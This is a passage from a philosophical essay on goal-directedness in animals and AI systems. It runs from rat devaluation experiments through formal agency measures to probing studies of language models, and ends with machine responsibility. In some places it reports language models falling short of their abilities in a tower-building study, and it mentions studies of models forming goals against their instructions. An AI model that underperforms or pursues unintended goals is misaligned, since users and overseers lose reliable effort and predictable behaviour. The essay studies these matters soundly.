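Habits have also been hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In one version, participants learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants they had done so, and ran nine test trials that, unknown to the participants, involved no shocks. Someone acting for a goal should respond only to the signal for the wrist still connected, whereas someone with a habit should tend to respond to both.

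This test is easier than the rats' because the experimenters tell people what has changed, whereas a rat may have to taste the food again to find out. But if an instruction is enough to stop an action people have practised many times, something they represent about its outcome must be controlling it. That is hard to reconcile with McFarland's 1989 claim that even people's goals are a delusion.

### Plovers and scrub-jays

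Researchers can rarely spoil an animal's goal outside the laboratory. The piping plover, a small shorebird, feigns a broken wing when a predator approaches its young. Okasha reports that Carolyn Ristau found the display was highly sensitive to the predator's position and movement. She argued that the bird wants to lead the predator away from its young, and that only this explains the precision and timing of its behaviour.

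A rival explanation would need more than the rule "flap one wing when a predator comes near", since that rule does not depend on the predator's path. It might add that the bird keeps the predator at a certain distance and on the side away from the young. This would be feedback, like the torpedo's steering, and the bird would need no belief about what predators do when they see an injured bird.

An intruder that ignored injured birds but chased healthy ones would help decide between the two explanations. A plover that wanted to lead it away should eventually stop limping and try something else, while one with only the distance rule would go on limping. A single encounter would not be enough to decide. Bennett warns in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable" and that researchers need to study whole classes of situations.

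Scrub-jays store food and come back for it later. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson observed that the jays put off storing food if other birds were watching, and chose places that other birds couldn't see. They argued that the jays have beliefs, desires and memories, and that explanations of this behaviour fail if they leave these out.

A sceptic could propose that jays inherit two rules, one against storing food while another bird is in view and one in favour of hidden places. Selection could have produced both, because jays without them would have lost more food to thieves. But the sceptic would also have to explain how the birds cope with situations their ancestors never faced. Buckner's ravens, which guarded their food when they heard another raven and a peephole was open, are a better test of this than any number of ordinary thefts.

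### The spider's detour

Okasha suggests that a behaviour should count as goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that it cannot feasibly be explained without intentional states. By this standard, the behaviour of the plovers and jays would count without any lever-pressing experiments. However, whether an explanation without intentional states seems feasible depends partly on how hard people have looked for one.

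*Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. When something blocks its way, it may take a detour that puts the prey out of sight, and it appears to scan the terrain carefully before setting off. Observers may be too quick to conclude from this that the spider remembers where its prey is and plans a route.

Louise Barrett, as summarised by Okasha, argues that experiments reveal no planning by the spider. At each moment it chooses its direction by a rule of thumb that depends on whether horizontal lines are in its field of vision. Because of the layout of its surroundings, this rule takes it along the most direct route to the prey.

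On this account, the spider is like the watchman robot that steered by a lamp. Moving the lamp could fool the robot, and horizontal lines that lead away from the prey should fool the spider. A spider that had planned its route would have reason to ignore those lines.

The rule explains how the spider steers but not why it sets out. A hungry *Portia* might start a detour when a full one wouldn't, or might do so for one kind of prey and not another. So even if the spider doesn't plan its route, it may still represent something about its prey.

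### Are the criteria too strict?

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only with experimental evidence that it comes from a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will cause that outcome. Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can confirm or refute such a claim, because the result always depends on background assumptions. They also thought the approach took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

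An animal's surroundings could affect whether it meets the instrumental criterion. A rat loses little by pressing a lever fruitlessly for half an hour while it learns that the food has moved, but a plover that experimented with predators in this way might lose its young. Plovers have never had much opportunity to learn by trial and error what works, so a plover could want to lead a predator away and still fail the criterion.

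One dispute concerned chicks that kept approaching a food bowl under an *omission schedule*, an arrangement in which a particular action prevents the reward. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching gets them food, since they got food about 30 per cent of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. Then the experimenters cancelled the food whenever it pecked:

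1. The pigeon pecks on every trial, so the food stops coming.
2. The signal no longer predicts food, and the pecking dies out.
3. The food returns because the pigeon isn't pecking.
4. The signal predicts food again, and the pigeon starts to peck.

The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food without pecking made it peck again, although this should have weakened any belief that pecking brought food.

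This is a good answer about the pigeon, and perhaps about the chicks. But it shows only that one kind of behaviour isn't rational in the required sense, not that every animal with a goal must be able to learn new causal links. Okasha, who cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers as well as Allen and Bekoff, thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. He says an animal may need causal learning to reason "if I were to do x, I would get y", but could act on belief-like and desire-like states without reasoning in this way.

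Heyes and Dickinson's best argument is that if evolution has fitted an animal well to its surroundings, its behaviour will look rational in natural conditions whether or not it has beliefs. To find out whether it has them, researchers have to put it in conditions where its usual behaviour stops working. Allen and Bekoff mention a bee's "cognitive map" as a possible intentional state, but Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that the map is about anything *for the bee* unless the map can guide behaviour that makes sense given what it represents.

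So it is reasonable to treat meeting the criteria as good evidence that an animal represents a goal, and failing them as weak evidence that it doesn't. In Heyes and Dickinson's own example, hungry rats learn to work for sugar solution, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty instead. Their behaviour changes only if they have already drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the rats weren't working for the sugar.

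The criteria are not very strict by some philosophers' standards. In 1985, Dickinson described rats as having knowledge in something like propositional form. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, points out that such claims have large implications, because reasoning implies having concepts and, on some views, self-consciousness. Explaining the devaluation experiments doesn't require assuming that much, since a rat could combine what it has learned about the lever and the food without thinking about itself or its reasons.

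O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes an agent of roughly this kind. She imagines a cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog approaching, and retreats to lie in the sun and watch. The cat has desire-like states and adjusts to obstacles, but it never judges that the dog is a reason to stop, whereas a child who decides not to take an apple because it belongs to her friend does make this kind of judgement. O'Brien thinks one useful category of intentional agent can include both. The rats in the unrewarded test seem much closer to the cat than to the child.

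### Felt pleasure and the automaton

Even if a rat represents its food and how much it values that food, it may not feel that value. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, McFarland considers an animal with conflicting needs, such as one that is cold and hungry when the only food is out in the snow. In what he calls the hedonic model, feelings of pleasure and displeasure from different parts of the body combine, and the animal acts to maximise pleasure and minimise displeasure. In the automaton model, the animal adjusts automatically, and its design ensures that it reaches the best compromise.

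Both animals could stay in for the same time and then go out for the same food. For McFarland, the fundamental difference is that the quantity the animal maximises is explicit in the hedonic model and implicit in the automaton. The two-resource robot is an automaton in this sense, because it keeps its total cost low without representing that total.

He discusses the physiologist Michel Cabanac's experiments on human trade-offs. In some, people received money for enduring discomfort, and in others they paid for sandwiches that they found more or less tasty. An experimenter can ask people, unlike rats, what they felt and why they chose as they did. Cabanac assumed that weighing pleasure against money must involve a conscious mental component, since a banknote has no taste or temperature.

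McFarland doubted that even trade-offs involving money require consciousness, because a subliminal process can apparently take the place of a conscious motive. A person who says she paid extra for a sandwich because it was delicious may be wrong about why she paid that much, even if she is right about the taste.

His contrast also conflates whether the quantity is explicit with whether the animal feels it. An engineer could give the two-resource robot one circuit that adds up its costs as a single voltage, and another that picks whichever action lowers the voltage fastest. The total would then be explicit, with a bearer and a user, but hardly anyone would think the robot suffered when the voltage rose. Cabanac's experiments may show that people have some common scale for comfort, taste and money without showing that the comparison is conscious.

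The finding that rats may have to taste spoiled sugar again fits the hedonic model well, since the taste could disgust them and so lower the value they give it. But an automaton would also have to taste the sugar if it stored a value for each food and revised it using signals from its mouth and gut. The experiment is evidence that the rat stores a value, but we can't tell from it whether the rat feels anything.

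### What would persuade McFarland

McFarland could reply to the devaluation experiments that the rats may be trading off costs and benefits without having a goal. In Spier's simulation, an agent that weighed deficits against what was available stopped working for a food once the food's value had dropped to zero, and a rat might work the same way.

But that explanation needs more than the original cue-and-deficit rule. The rats in the 1981 experiments had an aversion to one of two foods, and reduced their pressing more if that food came from the lever. To do the same, the agent needs a record of which device produces which food and a separate value for each food, and it must use both to decide what to do. The record and the values would have physical bearers, and the decision process would be their user. By McFarland's 2008 standard, that is explicit representation, whether or not the agent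 also makes trade-offs.

He could still say that the rat represents food and its value but not the goal of having eaten, just as the robot that passed the food on its way to the water represented no goal of having drunk. This distinction seems weak. If a rat presses because it has stored information that pressing brings a certain food, and presses less because it no longer values that food, then a represented outcome is guiding its behaviour. That is what most people mean by acting for a goal, though it doesn't show that the rat has an intention in the full human sense.

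The brain experiments would probably matter more to McFarland, because he wanted a representation that someone could identify apart from its role. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, close to the region that Coutureau and Killcross inactivated, ignore the value of the food even after little training. This suggests where to look for what carries the representation. But finding a region that the rat needs in order to use a representation isn't the same as finding the representation, so McFarland could consistently still say that the evidence was incomplete.

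He could have tried a version of the test on Border, who yipped when she wanted to go out. Suppose he had carried her into the garden several times, without waiting for a yip, and the sprinklers had soaked her each time. If she had then yipped less at the door on a dry day, before anyone let her out, that would have been evidence that her yipping depended on what she expected to find outside. It wouldn't have shown that she was trying to tell him anything, because the same result could occur if she treated him merely as a means of getting the door open.

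## Testing artificial agents for goals

Researchers can rerun an artificial agent's behaviour with one thing changed, which McFarland couldn't do with Border's morning. They can start the agent from the same position as often as they like, move its target by editing a file, and read or alter any number inside it. They still need to decide what would count as finding a goal.

### Every behaviour maximises something

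One way to look for an agent's goal is to find a utility function that the agent's behaviour maximizes. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a very capable AI would have to maximize a utility function, because others could exploit any inconsistency in its preferences.

Rohin Shah objected that fitting a utility function to an agent proves nothing about goals, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, one such function gives a score of 1 to the exact history of what the system did and 0 to every other history. By this measure, a robot that only twitches and a stone are both perfect maximisers.

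A function like this only restates the behaviour, so we can't use it to predict what the robot would do in another room. A better test would compare a goal with another explanation of the same behaviour, or limit which goals are allowed before anyone observes the system.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal it is trying to achieve. An observer first treats the two descriptions as equally likely, then watches the system and uses Bayes' rule to favour whichever predicted its behaviour better.

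Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it makes five moves towards a lamp. Under the agent model, the robot is heading for the lamp but occasionally slips, so each of these moves has a probability of 0.8. Under the device model, the robot moves at random, so each move has a probability of 0.25.

1. The agent model gives all five moves a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.328.
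2. The device model gives them 0.25⁵, or about 0.001.
3. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.001), or about 0.997.

Now suppose the observer considers a different device that stores this particular route and follows it with probability 0.9 at each move. Such a device would make the five moves with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The probability that the robot is an agent falls to 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.590), or about 0.36, although its moves are the same.

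The conclusion therefore depends on which devices the observer considers. But it would be unfair to choose the stored route only after watching the robot, as Shah's trick does with utility functions. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible routes of five moves. If the observer must divide the device's prior probability equally among them before watching, the stored-route explanation predicts the five moves exactly as well as random movement does, and the probability of an agent goes back up to 0.997.

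The calculation should also penalize the agent model for its flexibility. If there were four lamps and the observer had no idea which one the robot might be after, only about a quarter of the agent model's share of the probability would go to the right lamp, and the probability of an agent would be about 0.988.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a maze that contained four balloons. Their devices could respond only to the cell directly ahead and the last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Their agents had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The results mostly match what people would say. When the triangle went round in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the method strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as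 an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. The device description was much better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description was much better if they could occasionally change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer and call the probability subjective.

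The method has trouble with agents that have false beliefs. A beginner who loses to a grandmaster is trying to win, but she makes bad moves because she doesn't foresee her opponent's replies. These mistakes aren't random, and she may make the same one every time.

It also can't distinguish between McFarland's grades. The watchman that steers by a lamp and the one with stored coordinates could follow identical paths to the charging plate and so get identical scores. Both would probably count as agents here, because a device that sees only the cell in front of it can't steer by a distant lamp. A high score is evidence that a system is at least goal-seeking, but not that anything inside it represents the goal.

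### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world in a different way. They argue that we therefore have to look at what a system would do if the world worked differently, and give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but that isn't why it is there, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

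Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left only 30 per cent. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that is an agent will switch to going left, given enough trials to find out.

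This is close to Dickinson's instrumental criterion for rats. By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The policy is frozen after training and no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

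That is a precise version of the idea that simple machines get their goals from their makers. Language models are a less clear case. A language model's weights are frozen too, but someone can tell it in the prompt that the switch now cools the room, and it may act differently. If it does, it seems to meet the definition without help from its training process.

Ward and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of causal model to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if it would have been just as willing to act otherwise had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the watchman opens a door to get to its charging plate and lets in cold air. It wouldn't open the door if it were going to be charged anyway, but it would still open it if the cold air were going to come in anyway. So it intends to charge and doesn't intend to cool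 the warehouse.

This separates the outcomes an agent aims at from the side effects of its actions, as any account of intention must. But it assumes we already know what the agent prefers, and it would apply to a very simple robot as long as the robot's choices depended on outcomes in the right way. Someone who thinks intending to do something involves being set on it, as the runner is set on catching her train, will want more than this.

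### A score for goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their score on how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has the goal. They use "goal-directed" in a wider sense than McFarland, since they don't require an internal representation. For a single decision, the score is:

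score = average of [ln *p* − ln (1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of available actions, and *p* is the probability that a model of an agent with this goal assigns to the action the system took. The model's one adjustable setting is how reliably the agent acts on its goal, and the score uses the value that best predicts the system's actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of ln *p* is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that picks at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it too is responding to the cheese.

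Shah's trick could still undermine the measure, because any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the goal can be "to do exactly these actions". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals that concern things in the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not the actions themselves. They note that asking how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text wouldn't be very informative.

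They also found that easy goals produce low scores. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and scored the best possible policy at each size for the goal of reaching the target. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by accident.

A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. This rules out saying that a stone wants cheese, but it causes a problem when the thing sought doesn't exist. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero however hard it searches. The salmon whose stream has dried up would also score zero for reaching running water in its home stream, although it might score well for reaching the place where the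 water used to be.

I suspect MacDermott and colleagues would accept this, since they describe the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that the researcher measured the wrong variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the difficulty is more fundamental. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow, and it may want it now or later. These different goals all predict the same movements in an ordinary maze. This is the problem of Scheffler's cat. Researchers can partly address it by swapping the cheese for bread, but they can't test every possible description of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not how much of some objective property the system has.

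### Ability and effort

A test that measures only success cannot distinguish having a goal from being good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by assessing how fully a model uses its abilities.

In one experiment, language models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. One task was to build the tallest tower possible from two blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was noisy, with a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, so a model with the goal of building the tallest tower should measure each block several times.

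The researchers also had each model estimate the height of a block as a separate task. They used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully while building. The score is the model's actual improvement over random performance, divided by the improvement in the simulation. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, careful ones would average 18, and the model's towers average 17, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measuring ability allows.

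Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly in the same order when the researchers knocked down a tower and watched whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

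Everitt and colleagues consider another explanation for the low scores, which is that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be trading accuracy for brevity, the kind of compromise McFarland expected of animals. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect either half-hearted pursuit of that goal or a compromise with another one.

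In these tests the goal is stated explicitly in the prompt, which contains the words "build the highest tower". If the researchers ask for two equal towers instead, the model does something else. The instruction resembles the setting on Cziko's thermostat, since someone else chose it and the system uses it. Having an explicit goal is some reason to place the models above goal-seeking on McFarland's scale, but the goal is represented in the prompt, and behaviour alone doesn't show what happens to that representation inside the model.

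### Reading motives from transcripts

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may give evidence of their motives. In one transcript from the blocks study, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were over 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower.

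The transcript is good evidence that the model had the information that more measurements would help. It is much weaker evidence about why the model went ahead without them, because two different explanations predict the same words. The model might have been impatient and wanted to finish, or its training might have made it likely to move on after one round of measurements, without any aim of finishing quickly.

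To find out, researchers could change something that should affect the model's behaviour only if one of the explanations is right, as the devaluation experiments did with the rats' food. They could tell the model that finishing early has no value, or that the session will last an hour whatever it does. It should then take more measurements if it was aiming to finish quickly, but might not if it had only a trained tendency to move on.

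The closest the study came to this was testing how encouragement affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability. Its effort therefore depends partly on what it is told, but most of the shortfall looks more like a trained tendency than a choice it would give up once it had no reason for it.

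Rajcic and Søgaard are also wary of studies that use reasoning logs to show that language models form goals that go against their instructions. Someone has to interpret the logs, which makes the results subjective, and it is often unclear whether the same behaviour would occur outside the test. The written reasoning could also misstate why the model acted as it did, just as people can be wrong about why they made a choice, and training on human writing gives a model many plausible motives to copy. A stated motive can suggest what to test, but the evidence comes from changing the facts it mentions and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

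### A key that opens nothing

A more recent study did include something like a change in a thing's value. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

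About 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on 7 × 7 grids, compared with about 79 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. A model that had merely learned to favour certain directions should have done worse on some of these versions, so the result suggests that this model's moves depended on where the goal was.

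The researchers then added a key. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded every time. In another, they removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in about 67 per cent of runs.

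Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help players progress in games. If so, its detours to the useless key are like flicking a broken light switch out of habit. The goal in the prompt controlled most of the model's behaviour, but a trained tendency interfered.

The two-path result is limited evidence, because the model lost nothing by taking the path with the key. If the two paths had been equally attractive, it would have picked up the key about half the time, so 67 per cent is a modest bias. The grid without a door is better evidence, since fetching the key there sometimes took the model out of its way.

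### What a capable agent has to know

Researchers can sometimes learn more from behaviour than the tests so far suggest. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment that predicts what its actions will lead to. The better the agent performs, and the more steps it can handle in sequence, the more accurate the model must be.

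The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a robot expects a door to stick. We have it try the door ten times and let it choose between two goals: the door sticks at most three times, or it sticks more than three times. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. We then repeat the offer with four, five and so on, and estimate what the robot expects from the number at which it switches. If it had no information about the door, it couldn't keep choosing well.

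The theorem doesn't apply to every system that behaves as if it had a goal. A lamp-following robot has one goal and can't take on others, and even a more flexible robot wouldn't need a model if its goals never took more than one step. The proof also assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which is seldom true of real environments.

McFarland could accept all of this. The theorem shows that a capable agent's choices imply information about the world, but the proof doesn't examine the agent's internal workings, so it can't establish whether that information is explicit in his sense. A model of the world also isn't a goal, just as a map of a city doesn't show where its owner is going.

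### Looking inside

Arghal and colleagues also studied what GPT-OSS-20B represents. They recorded the numbers inside the network at particular moments and trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers what was in each square of the grid. If the probe succeeds on new grids, the numbers must contain that information.

The probe partly succeeded in reconstructing the maps. On 11 × 11 grids it identified about 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 39 per cent for a simpler probe that could only add up weighted inputs. Walls were often missing from the reconstructed maps, but the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

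The researchers found that, on average, about 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the blurry map that the probe had recovered. They infer that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This idea is attractive because it would let researchers distinguish a mistaken agent from an aimless one, which neither Bayes' rule nor a success rate can do.

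But 58 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four possible moves are equally good, so a wrong map will make some bad moves look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map did. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to pick one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more of the moves, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

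They also found traces of plans. Just before the model gave its first move, a probe could predict that move about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Predicting several moves in advance was much harder. From recordings made before the model started to reason, the probe got the first five moves all correct about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the model had reasoned, the next move was easier to recover but the map was harder, with accuracy on the map falling from about 75 to 60 per cent.

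A probe shows only that a model contains information. The model may not use that information, just as a tree does not use the record of its age in its rings. To show that a model uses its internal map, researchers have to change the map and see whether the model goes somewhere else.

Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the numbers inside the model with numbers from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different square. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. So there is probably a bearer for the goal's location, but nobody has shown that the model steers using the one the probes found. By McFarland's standard, the model's steering is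 a promising candidate for goal-directed behaviour, but the evidence is incomplete.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can work in general. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think it failed because networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that there is no common sign of it.

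The experiment gives reason not to expect goals to look alike in every system. However, each network had learned only to separate two groups of points, which is barely a goal. The classifier also had only the weights to work from, whereas a probe records what happens inside one network as it runs. A probe could therefore still find where one network stores its target, even though the classifier found no common sign of a goal across a thousand networks.

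They also cite research suggesting that mice track their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself. This is a more serious worry for anyone using McFarland's grades, because a robot that represented "three-quarters of the way there" would have an explicit representation that guided its behaviour and depended on the goal, but might have no representation of the charging plate.

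The clearest evidence of a represented plan comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies this network, which learned the game by trial and error. Its designers hadn't given it an explicit model of the game or a procedure for planning, but it played as if it were thinking ahead.

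The researchers guessed which concepts would be useful for planning, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square, and looked for them inside the network. They found that the network forms plans for getting boxes to targets before it makes the moves. When they altered these plans inside the network, its play changed to match.

This is much like overwriting the coordinates in the watchman's memory. The plan has a bearer, which the researchers could find and edit, and a user, since the network's moves depended on it. The result also partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard. People can disagree about whether to describe the network as wanting the boxes on the targets, but whether editing a particular part of it changes where a box goes doesn't depend on who is watching.

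By McFarland's definition, there is therefore a strong case that the Sokoban network is goal-directed, even though nobody programmed it to plan. It represents a route for the boxes, but it may not need to represent the goal, because the target squares stay visible throughout the game. The researchers could hide the targets halfway through a puzzle and see whether the network finishes it. If it did, and if editing its record of the target locations made it push the boxes to the wrong squares, it would be representing the goal as well as the route.

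## What the answer changes for responsibility and moral standing

If the Sokoban network pushes a box into the wrong corner, it loses a game, but a warehouse robot that did the same with a real crate could crush someone's foot. Whether the robot had a goal matters less than one might expect in deciding who is responsible for the injury. It may matter more in deciding whether anyone could wrong the robot.

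### A robot that could deserve blame

The upgrades to the night watchman robot in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* lead towards a robot that people could hold accountable. McFarland thought such a robot would need its own values as well as its designers'. The watchman with stored coordinates has a goal in McFarland's sense, but it falls well short of accountability because it can't consider whether reaching the charging plate is worth knocking over a cleaner.

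A robot might come to have its own values by adjusting the ones it started with, but McFarland held that this learning must depend on some values the robot can't change. Suppose a robot watchman starts out valuing thorough patrols and quiet ones equally, and after a year it puts thoroughness first. For this change to be an improvement, the robot needs a standard to judge it by, such as fewer thefts. If it could revise that standard too, it would need another standard to revise it by.

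Dennett, who reviewed the book, thought McFarland had missed the possibility that engineers could build a robot able to undo even its initial values and adopt a new highest good, although doing so might be unwise. The argument about standards doesn't rule this out, because a standard only has to stay fixed while the robot is using it. The watchman could use its concern about theft to decide how much quiet matters, and years later use its concern for quiet to decide how much theft matters. Similarly, some constitutions let legislators use the amendment procedure to change the procedure itself.

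Dennett suggested that this power might be the only way to make a robot that could deserve punishment or reward. That seems too strong for reward, since a woman who helps an injured stranger deserves credit even if nothing could make her stop caring about injured people. The claim is more convincing for punishment, because many people would blame a thief less if his upbringing had left him permanently unable to see anything wrong with theft.

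As Dennett says, the power is dangerous. A watchman that could deserve punishment for letting thieves in could also decide that theft doesn't matter. By McFarland's own market test, few buyers would prefer it to a watchman with fixed values.

The law might require less. The legal article *Robot Criminals* proposes that a robot could be criminally liable if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Calling the robot a criminal would then censure what it did and might relieve some of the victims' distress. But the ability to communicate reasons is easily mistaken for the ability to make moral decisions and act on them. A language model can produce a fluent moral reason for almost anything, and that reason may have little to do with why it acted.

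Most philosophers deny that robots can be responsible. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, lists the usual grounds: robots lack consciousness, intentionality or empathy, and holding them accountable seems senseless. Gogoshin questions these grounds by looking at how people actually hold one another responsible. Blame often changes how people behave, and a robot could change in response to blame without feeling guilty. However, a spam filter also changes when someone marks a message as junk, and nobody thinks that person has held the filter responsible. On any of these views, a robot needs much more than a represented goal before it can deserve blame.

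### Who answers for the machine

If the robot can't be held responsible for the harm, people have to be. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an AI system can have minimal agency, which requires only that it do something by itself in its surroundings according to a goal or norm. An animal's goals can be survival and reproduction, but an AI system gets its goals from people through research and design, and any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals of theirs.

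Her main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the patient's answers are ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to get help. Erring in that direction makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help, but someone who studied only the software's calculations wouldn't find that out.

Popa uses this account to argue against what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap". A learning machine may do things its programmers neither specified nor could predict. It seems unfair to blame them for what they couldn't control, so there may be nobody to blame. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore what people wanted it for. She would ask which human goals the machine was built to serve, and which other norms it should not have broken while serving them.

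In one of the cases Popa takes from Matthias, a robot toy learns to run around the flat and collides with a child, injuring her. Running around may well have served the toy's purpose of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that the designers should have built in. Popa would also assign some responsibility to the institutions that approve such machines and issue their safety certificates.

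Investigators can use this approach even when nobody understands a machine's inner workings, by comparing its inputs and outputs with the purpose its makers stated. If the makers were pursuing a different aim, Popa wants regulators to note the discrepancy and hold the makers to account.

Her claim that human goals are *constitutive* of the machine's agency is harder to accept. The engineers who rewarded a robot for removing blue objects never wanted it to learn to shoot round ones instead. If the robot has that goal, it isn't a sub-goal of anything they wanted. They should still answer for the broken plates, because they released the robot without finding out what it had learned. People hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite on similar grounds, though hardly anyone thinks the bite was the owner's goal.

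So Popa's conclusion about responsibility doesn't need her theory of whose goal it is. The theory also leaves some cases in which nobody is to blame. The toy's makers might have tested it in a hundred homes and met every standard, and it might still hit a child because of a reflection nobody could have foreseen. Tracing the toy's purpose back to them doesn't show that they did anything wrong. *Robot Criminals* also allows that sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault. The law can still make the manufacturer pay for the injury, since compensation doesn't have to imply blame.

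### Goals that come from training

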